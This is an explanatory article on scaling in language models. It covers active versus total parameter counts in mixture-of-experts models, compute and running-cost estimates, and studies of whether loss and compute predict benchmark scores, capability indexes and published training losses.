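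The name of that model has misled many people. *Aurora* (2023), a paper on adapting it to Chinese, describes it as "8 experts, each with 7 billion parameters", which would make 56 billion. According to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), it has 47 billion in total, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. The difference arises because the experts share everything outside the feed-forward networks, including attention and the embeddings. Sebastian Raschka gives a simple way to do the count. If the shared parts have S parameters and each expert has P, added up over all the layers, then:

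total parameters = S + 8P = 47 billion

active parameters = S + 2P = 13 billion

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 6P = 34 billion, so P is about 5.7 billion and S about 1.7 billion. One expert and the shared parts together have a little over 7 billion parameters, which explains the "7B" in the name. Multiplying that figure by eight overstates the model's total because it counts the shared parts eight times.

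### Which count goes into the compute formula

For MoE models, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token must count only active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reports that the rule then gives a good estimate of training compute.

Counting total rather than active parameters can make a large difference. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

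With active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With total parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is 18 times too high. It would put V3 at six times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when its training compute was about a third of the threshold. It would also imply that V3 took 190 times as much compute as GPT-3, when it took about ten times as much, and would make DeepSeek's low reported training cost look impossible.

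### Do experts save training compute?

Early evidence suggested that MoE models would lose their advantage as they grew. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind. They took six sizes of dense model and gave each one between 2 and 512 experts, using three routing methods. The simplest method had no learned router. It divided the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and used the remainder to pick an expert. Even this method lowered the loss, so part of the benefit comes simply from having more parameters.

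Adding experts improved models of every size that Clark and colleagues tried, but it improved large models less than small ones. If that trend continued, dense models would eventually be the better choice.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, blamed the trend on the design of the experiment. Clark and colleagues had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size, so their largest models had too little data to make use of their extra parameters. The Chinchilla study had found the same fault in the large dense models of the time. (Hoffmann and Borgeaud, who led that study, were also among Clark's co-authors.)

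Krajewski and colleagues also dropped the assumption that an expert must be as large as the feed-forward network it replaces. They split each expert into smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which keeps the number of active parameters the same but gives the router many more combinations to choose from. They trained over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters, on 16 to 130 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law that included expert size. Smaller experts gave a lower loss, up to a point. In a test of actual training time, splitting each expert into 8 worked best, because with 16 the added routing time outweighed the benefit of smaller experts.

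By the study's equation, an MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and above 10^25 FLOP the dense model would need more than 40 times as much. The second figure is much less reliable because it requires extrapolating the equation by a factor of more than 3,000. Even if every parameter in the study's largest MoE model had been active, training it would have taken only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. But the study does show that the shrinking advantage was not an inherent limit of the MoE design.

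Later experiments varied the sparsity, the share of experts that are inactive. Abnar and colleagues trained models of different sizes and sparsities on fixed compute budgets. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one but fewer active parameters, so the same compute could train it on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five budgets in a separate set of runs. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), researchers at Tencent and the University of Macau drew on 446 runs and found that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the total number of parameters grows.

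The clearest test of the savings is *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for which a team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The team measured "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs. Leverage grew as the active share fell and as the compute budget rose, both as power laws. From these power laws, the team predicted that a model using about 3% of its experts per token would have a leverage of over 7 at 10^22 FLOP.

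They then trained such a model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model to compare it with:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 1 trillion | 5.1 × 10^21 |
| Dense model | 6.1 billion | 6.1 billion | 1 trillion | 3.7 × 10^22 |

(The compute figures come from the 6 FLOP rule.) The MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a range of benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than a fitted curve, because the team made the prediction before training the models. It also shows why neither total nor active parameter count is a good proxy for ability. Ling-mini-beta has almost three times as many total parameters as the dense model and a seventh as many active parameters, yet the two performed about equally well.

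No single multiplier converts every MoE model into an "equivalent" dense one. Krajewski and colleagues estimate a 20-fold saving in compute at a budget where Tian and colleagues would expect less than a 7-fold saving from their design. The two teams used different expert sizes, training data and dense baselines, so any conversion needs to cite the study it relies on.

### Comparisons at equal memory

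All these savings are in arithmetic, and an MoE model needs more memory to achieve them. Abnar and colleagues say they left out the overhead of memory and of communication between chips, which may rise with sparsity. For a developer with limited hardware, a fairer test compares models with the same total parameters as well as the same compute.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, ran that test as part of a study of over 280 models. They compared a dense model of 1.1 billion parameters with MoE models that had the same total, split among two or four experts per layer. The MoE models had fewer active parameters, so the same compute covered more tokens, and they reached a lower loss. Once trained, the two-expert model needed 36% fewer FLOP per token than the dense model, and the four-expert model needed 61% fewer. The paper's rule of thumb is that a model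 with up to eight experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if the number of training tokens is multiplied by the number of experts, so a model with four experts would need four times the tokens. The rule suits developers with plenty of text, since the MoE model's advantage comes from training on more tokens.

The advantage disappears when the budget is large and memory is tight. This table gives the best number of experts according to their fitted law, where 1 means a dense model:

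| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB of memory | 80 GB of memory | 640 GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

With a small memory and a large training budget, a developer can already train a dense model on a huge number of tokens. Training on even more tokens helps little, so it is better to use every parameter on every token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* reports in one part that the best sparsity for a model of fixed size falls as the budget grows, and in another that it rises. The table supports the first version, although its bottom rows are extrapolations because the largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters in total.

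The absolute numbers from this law also need some caution. For a dense model trained with 10^22 FLOP, the predicted optimum is 18.8 billion parameters and 88.6 billion tokens, or about 5 tokens per parameter, far below Chinchilla's 20. With 32 experts and the same compute, it is 12.2 billion active parameters and 136.9 billion tokens, or about 11 tokens per active parameter. The shift towards fewer active parameters and more tokens matches the other teams' findings and is more reliable than either ratio.

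### Extra experts help recall more than reasoning

Loss averages over every kind of token, so a lower loss might come from knowing more facts, reasoning better, or both. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two with artificial tasks.

*Mixture of Parrots* tested memory by training models on invented phone books with between 100,000 and 3 million entries. It measured the largest book from which a model could return at least 90% of the numbers correctly. The size of that book depended on the model's total parameter count. MoE models matched dense models of the same total size, even when they used only 2 of 64 experts for each token. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

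In a test of reasoning, models had to find the shortest path between two points in 50-point networks they had not seen before. Adding experts barely improved accuracy, and the number of active parameters predicted it better.

The researchers then trained models on ordinary text and on mathematics, about 65 billion tokens of each, and saw a similar split. MoE models did about as well as dense models of the same total size on questions about facts, but worse on common-sense and mathematics problems.

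Other experiments support the result on memory. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a paper on compressed models, cites one in which a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. The model held only 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model of the same total size when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times less when each appeared 100 times. If storage depended on active parameters, it should have held about 11 times less. *MoRE* (2026) reports that a new kind of expert layer, which has more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic, also memorised more phone-book entries.

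The effect of adding experts on reasoning is less settled. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a large family of models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the width, the number of experts (from 8 to 256) and the number of experts each token used (from 2 to 16). As they added experts, the training loss kept falling and answers to trivia questions kept improving, but performance on school mathematics problems improved at first and then got worse. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token tended to do better at mathematics.

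Part of the decline was probably due to a shortage of data. Every model was trained on the same text, so adding experts reduced the number of tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters in these runs. DeepSeek-V3 had 22 tokens per total parameter, so the study does not imply that its 671 billion parameters damaged its reasoning.

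The studies' results also differ on how models with equal loss perform on tasks. Jelassi and colleagues found that MoE and dense models with the same perplexity reasoned about equally well. Abnar and colleagues found no difference on most tasks, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. Nakamura and colleagues found a clear penalty in mathematics. The teams also classify the tests differently. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, as a test of reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as a test of memory.

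Nakamura and colleagues tested whether later reinforcement learning or extra compute at the time of use could make up the difference, and the pattern stayed the same. Abnar and colleagues found that writing out reasoning steps helped MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. These findings are compatible because the first compares MoE models with each other and the second compares them with dense models. But all the models were small by current standards and had far less reinforcement learning than a commercial model gets.

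Jelassi and colleagues also proved a theorem about single-layer MoE transformers. Below a certain width, no number of experts lets such a model determine whether a network of points contains a path of exactly two steps between two given points, though a dense model with the same total parameters can. Real MoE models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the theorem doesn't limit what they can work out.

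### What an MoE model costs to run

The two counts also determine different resource requirements for running a model. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) suggests this is why developers now put both in their models' names. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for instance, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active.

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its parameters, but its compute per token depends on how many are active. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, which requires 17 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Its 37 billion active parameters would fit on one such chip, but the active set changes from token to token, so all the experts have to be kept in memory. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, V3 needs 74 billion FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same total size would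 need 1.3 trillion.

V3 can sometimes run at nearly the same speed and cost as a dense model with 37 billion parameters. When a model reads a long prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so a chip fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it many times. Arithmetic then takes up most of the time, so speed and cost depend mainly on the number of active parameters.

Writing an answer is different, because the model produces one token at a time. A provider can still fetch parameters once for many users by serving them together, but each user then waits longer, so answering quickly means serving fewer users at once. Epoch AI calculates that on Nvidia's H100 chip, fetching parameters takes longer than the arithmetic when fewer than about 300 tokens are being processed at once. Together, those tokens use many of the experts, so the chip has to fetch far more than one token's active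 parameters, and the advantage of a small active count largely disappears.

MoE models keep some advantage even then, because they tend to have fewer layers than dense models of the same total size and to send less data between chips. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which takes all this into account, is that an MoE model that uses one in eight of its experts costs about as much to run, when writing short texts, as a dense model half its total size. If it uses one in four, it costs about as much as a dense model 65% of its total size. By this rule, Mixtral 8x22B, a larger relative of Mixtral 8x7B with 140 billion parameters, would cost about as much to run as a dense model with 90 billion.

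The rule depends on Epoch AI's decision to give half the weight to fetching parameters and a quarter each to the number of layers and the traffic between chips. A provider with different hardware or customers willing to wait longer would get a different answer. Sebastian Raschka advises using total parameters to estimate memory, using active parameters for a first estimate of arithmetic, and measuring speed directly.

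### Rumoured sizes and what people infer from them

Outsiders can sometimes guess a model's size from its speed and price. By Epoch AI's reasoning above, speed is a better guide to the total parameter count than to the active count. The public has only such guesses and leaks for many of the best-known models.

The most familiar figure is the rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Epoch AI uses it as a working assumption, along with 16 experts, two of them in use at a time, and 275 billion active parameters. If these figures are right, GPT-4 costs about as much to run as a dense model of 275 billion parameters when it reads a prompt, and as one of about 950 billion when it writes quickly. The total parameter count would therefore overstate its running cost in both cases.

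Newer rumours are no better supported. Latent Space's August 2026 newsletter issue *Death of Params* repeats estimates of 3 to 7 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Fable. In the same month, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 published *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, whose title reports a rumour that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6, has 10 trillion parameters. The article relies on posts on X. It first notes that GPT-6 would be more than five times the size of GPT-4 if the rumour is true, but later drops that condition and infers that GPT-6 will show unimaginable powers of logical reasoning and generalisation.

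This would not follow even if both sizes were correct. The article does not say how much text the model was trained on or how many of its 10 trillion parameters are active. About 550 billion would be active at DeepSeek-V3's ratio, while a dense model would use all 10 trillion and do about 18 times as much arithmetic per token. The MoE experiments also give less support for counting total parameters when measuring reasoning than when measuring other abilities.

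The article contains a counterexample. It describes OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5.5 as essentially post-training, reinforcement learning and extra inference compute applied to a base model from the time of GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4o has significantly fewer parameters than GPT-4. If both are right, OpenAI's best-known gains in reasoning came after its models got smaller.

### Do parameters store knowledge while FLOP determine intelligence?

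Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese AI company Z.ai, argued in August 2026 that people had become too attached to parameter counts. In a post quoted by Latent Space, Tang wrote that a parameter count is only meaningful alongside how much data the developer has, where the developer spends compute, and who will run the model under what conditions. In Tang's view, total parameters mainly determine how much a model can remember, while reasoning depends more on active parameters, the effective depth of the network and post-training. For example, finding a new software vulnerability means keeping track of a chain of 20 or more steps, which a model can't do just by remembering more known vulnerabilities.

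*从数参数到算算力*, a 钛媒体 article labelled as AI-generated, sums up the argument in the slogan "FLOPs are intelligence, parameters are knowledge". The slogan goes further than Tang's own list of factors.

The half of the claim about knowledge fits the evidence well. The phone-book tests, the trivia questions and the storage measurements all suggest that how much knowledge a model can store depends on its total parameter count, provided that the facts appear often enough in the training data.

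The half of the slogan about intelligence is only partly right. In its favour, Nakamura and colleagues found that models with more active compute reasoned better at the same training loss, and active parameters were the better guide to performance in the shortest-path test. But if FLOP alone determined intelligence, Ling-mini-beta should have done much worse than a dense model with seven times the training compute. It did slightly better, because its extra stored parameters made up for its lower training compute across a range of tasks. Nakamura and colleagues' mathematics results also depended on the amount of text per parameter, which the slogan leaves out.

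Tang's example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), it has the same design as GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter MoE model, but went through more post-training. It then got the highest score of any open model on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of how well models use the command line. Tang reports that the extra training took about a month and didn't change the total or active parameter counts.

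This is a very strong case against ranking models by size, although it comes from the company that sells the model. It gives less support to the idea that training FLOP are what matter. Z.ai used the extra FLOP to train on a large new collection of realistic engineering tasks, some of which would take an experienced engineer several days. The comparison can't separate the effect of the extra compute from the effect of better training tasks.

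## Studies that test whether loss and compute predict benchmark results

Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token. Sceptics object that people use models for abilities such as writing a working program or explaining a contract, not for their perplexity, and that no scaling law gives the amount of compute at which such an ability will appear. They accept that larger models have gained new abilities so far, but see no law behind this. If models can only do tasks that are well represented in their training text, the gains will stop once models have little left to learn from that text, and the earlier trend would give no sign of this beforehand.

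Loss and ability are different measurements, as sceptics point out, but they can still be correlated, and researchers have tested how strongly.

### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. If every model so far has scored at chance level on a task, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

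Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, two years before their paper on Chinchilla's parameter counts, that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose that an answer is 10 tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that mistakes are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p^10. Suppose also that the loss on these tokens, −ln p, halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

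| Relative compute | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Exact-match accuracy | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 74 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 121 |

Per-token accuracy rises from the start and then levels off, while exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. Per-token accuracy rises by 22 points between the two smallest models, but someone who saw only their exact-match scores might conclude that scale made no difference. Even the second model has some ability, since with 100 independent attempts at a question it would have an 84% chance of getting at least one right.

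The jump still matters to a user who needs the whole answer, but Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests that a forecaster might have predicted it by using a smoother metric. That doesn't always work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs stayed "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics. Smooth metrics are especially hard to find for tasks that combine several skills, because steady progress on most of the skills may not show until the weakest one is good enough.

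### Forecasts for individual benchmarks

OpenAI made one of the best-known early forecasts when it predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated from about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI noted that results on a single problem could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly.

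In "Observational Scaling Laws" (2024), Ruan and colleagues used existing models from many developers instead of training a series of their own. They inferred a few underlying abilities from the models' benchmark scores and related those abilities to compute. This costs much less than training new models, but the existing models differ in many ways besides compute.

Lourie and colleagues checked how often forecasts work for individual tasks, using 46 tasks from a 2024 study. In that study, Gadre and colleagues had reported that the average error across tasks followed the loss closely. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. Scores on the other 28 either fell with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or jumped.

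The text used to measure loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models did better on CoQA than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Tasks with S-shaped curves failed, so the 39% figure is not the share of abilities that anyone can predict. Some failures may also have come from the choice of models. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but it did in another set with a wider range of losses.

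Krajewski and colleagues got better results at Apple by training all the models themselves. They ran 130 experiments with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. For models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted an equation that goes straight from compute (C) to accuracy, with separate constants A and α for each benchmark:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was first corrected for guessing. The 10-token example above follows the same equation, because going from one token to ten multiplies A by 10 and leaves α unchanged. A curve that looks like a sudden jump can therefore be regular.

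Krajewski and colleagues fitted the equation to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, which contains science questions (0.5 points), and largest on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems (5.6 points). Earlier methods predicted the loss or a similar quantity first and then converted it into accuracy. The team found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better, because the errors of the two steps add up.

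This is good evidence against the claim that benchmark scores follow no regular pattern, but the forecasts covered a small increase in compute compared with the 70-fold jumps to GPT-3 and GPT-4. The team also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit, since such results are mostly noise. The method can therefore forecast how an ability will improve once models begin to show it, but not whether a new ability will appear.

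A close fit to past results doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a test that used one 7-billion-parameter model's results from its first 80,000 training steps to predict its HellaSwag score after 1.4 million steps. A curve based on loss fitted the early results closely (R² above 0.9), but its forecast was about 9 points too high. A forecast based on a measure tailored to the benchmark was off by 0.3 points.

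Average loss is an imperfect predictor of benchmark results, partly because it doesn't show how well a model predicts each token. Two models can have the same loss even if one is slightly unsure about every word and the other is nearly certain about ordinary words but very bad at predicting digits. They would probably not do equally well at arithmetic. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from the first 20% of a training run. Given the model's probability for each token, the network had an average error of 2.0 points. Standard S-shaped curves based on average loss had an error of 3.6 points, even when given the true future loss. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, a version of the network given only past accuracy did better than one also given average probabilities.

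Loss predicts average scores much better than scores on single tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Their mean accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against loss, regardless of size or method. This is compatible with Lourie and colleagues' result, because averaging smooths out the irregularities of single tasks. The models were close to chance on harder tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval, so for those the study measures how well they predicted the text of the correct answer. That measure is itself a kind of loss, so predicting it is weaker evidence about what the models could do.

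### The best score for a given amount of compute

Developers can post-train the same base model in many ways and get very different scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated what a good developer could achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used results for about 5,000 existing models and tested another 2,400 themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They did not use the highest score because outliers were common.

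At 10^24 FLOP, about three times the training compute of GPT-3, they estimated these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Difficult tasks from BIG-bench | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam-style questions | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
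| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. If a curve still held, about 98% of the newer models would score below it. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. This check can detect a curve that is too low but not one that is too high, because a curve that is too high can raise the share by at most 2 points, to 100%. A second measure of error, which also increases when a curve is too high, remained stable.

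The results for mathematics were different. In a related model based on parameters and release date, the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The attainable score on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, rose only from 15% to 52%. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. Better methods had greatly raised the MATH score attainable with that much compute, so the 53.9% in the table was probably already out of date.

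The study's tests over time compared models within the same range of compute, so they don't show that the curves hold for much larger budgets. Accounting for compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect. On newer models, the curves missed the 98% target by 2.2 points on average, while flat lines that ignored compute missed it by 3.6 points. Attainable scores still rose more steadily with compute than the scores of base models, which sometimes fell. Pretraining compute is therefore a better guide to the score a developer could achieve than to the score of a particular model.

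### How a capability index works

A benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models once they get nearly everything right. A capability index deals with this by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models and benchmarks on one scale. The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

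Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, in which C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
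|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the known scores. A model can be included without a score on every benchmark, but it must have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

The ECI scale is arbitrary, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150, just as 22 °C is not 10% hotter than 20 °C. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and provides curves for converting it into expected benchmark scores. A 10-point increase multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.

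Published scores can also change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. Epoch AI has since adopted a new statistical method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The new method could account for part of the gap between 166 and 174, so a careful comparison would use scores for both models from the same version of the index.

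An overall score can also hide differences between a model's scores in different subjects. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, and Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering with 167. A forum post, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), describes a rebuilt index with four axes, including one for scientific knowledge and one for acting as an agent. Zhang and colleagues found that three statistical factors explained about 95% of the variation in their benchmark scores, but only one of the three clearly rose with pretraining compute.

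### Why compute and scores rise together

Epoch AI doesn't use training compute or release dates to calculate the index, so the formula doesn't build in any correlation between the index and compute. But such a correlation wouldn't show that compute raised the scores, because newer models tend to be trained with better data and methods as well as more compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated the effect of compute while adjusting for each model's release date and developer. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

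They also estimated that advances shared across the industry between early 2023 and late 2024 raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. If a developer was also increasing compute fourfold a year, or about tenfold over those 20 months, a chart of its scores against compute would make compute look nearly twice as effective as it was, because the whole improvement would appear to come from the tenfold increase.

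The study reports two figures for compute that measure different things. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, many of which had similar budgets but different data and training. It explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, when the scores of the top models were split into parts due to compute, date, developer and the model itself. Compute makes a very large difference to scores when one model has thousands of times as much as another, but it explains much less of the difference between two models with similar budgets. Even after adjusting for date and developer, some models used their compute 41 times as efficiently as others.

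The frontier figure also depends on a compute estimate that is probably much too high. Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is four times the *New York Times* figure for GPT-6 Astra, a much later model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size. If the estimate is too high, the study overstates compute's contribution to GPT-4.5's score.

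Adjusting for date and developer removes only part of the confounding, because a developer may improve its data in the same model in which it increases compute. The compute figures also cover only parameters and training tokens, so they can miss the extra post-training that the best-funded models may get. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a commenter notes that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, which include most of the strongest ones.

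Developers can also train models on material resembling the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who found that this makes scores look more predictable. Krajewski and colleagues' experiments avoid most of these problems because one team varied the compute and kept the training recipe largely the same, but the models were small.

### New abilities and economic value

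The evidence supports a weaker version of the sceptics' claim. Researchers can forecast average scores over a moderate increase in compute and estimate the range of scores that good post-training can reach, but they can't reliably predict the compute or loss at which a specific new ability will first appear. Pachocki forecasts transformative capabilities at a particular loss without naming any. But this uncertainty doesn't support the sceptics' prediction that new abilities will stop appearing.

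Economic value is harder still to predict, because it depends on more than benchmark scores. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which six models tried 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index, and Mantell and Stewart summed up the result as "not yet". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of newer models on real tasks at Epoch AI. The six-model result comes from one small research organisation, and a model can save an employee hours without being able to replace them. To estimate that saving, a forecaster would need to measure the time people spend checking and correcting the model's work, which the index does not include.

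## The training losses OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

AI companies usually keep their pretraining losses secret, because competitors could use them to judge how good the companies' data and methods are. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. Most tests of how loss relates to ability use small models or models that anyone can download, so these figures are rare evidence about the leading commercial models. The two companies disagree about whether loss is a good basis for limiting the pace of AI development.

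### OpenAI's curve

A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a very good compressor, and that most other techniques only harness it. On this view, the base model's log-perplexity is the number to track when judging AI progress.

The published figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, it had already used its internal code this way for GPT-4.5 because models trained on much of the web have often seen public test questions or close variants of them. The test covers only one kind of text from one company, and OpenAI acknowledges that there isn't much of it.

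Raschka's explanation of the chart confirms that the figures use natural logarithms, so the usual conversion to perplexity applies. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese article on the post, gives these levels:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or ability that Pachocki ties to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
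| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A run of new results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, has a training loss of 0.761. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct next token was 47%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

The 0.76 level comes from OpenAI's own experience. The company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and when their loss reached about that level, solutions suddenly began appearing one after another in its Slack threads. Pachocki thinks deep-learning research could see a similar surge of results around 2027, once models contribute seriously to the design of pretraining algorithms.

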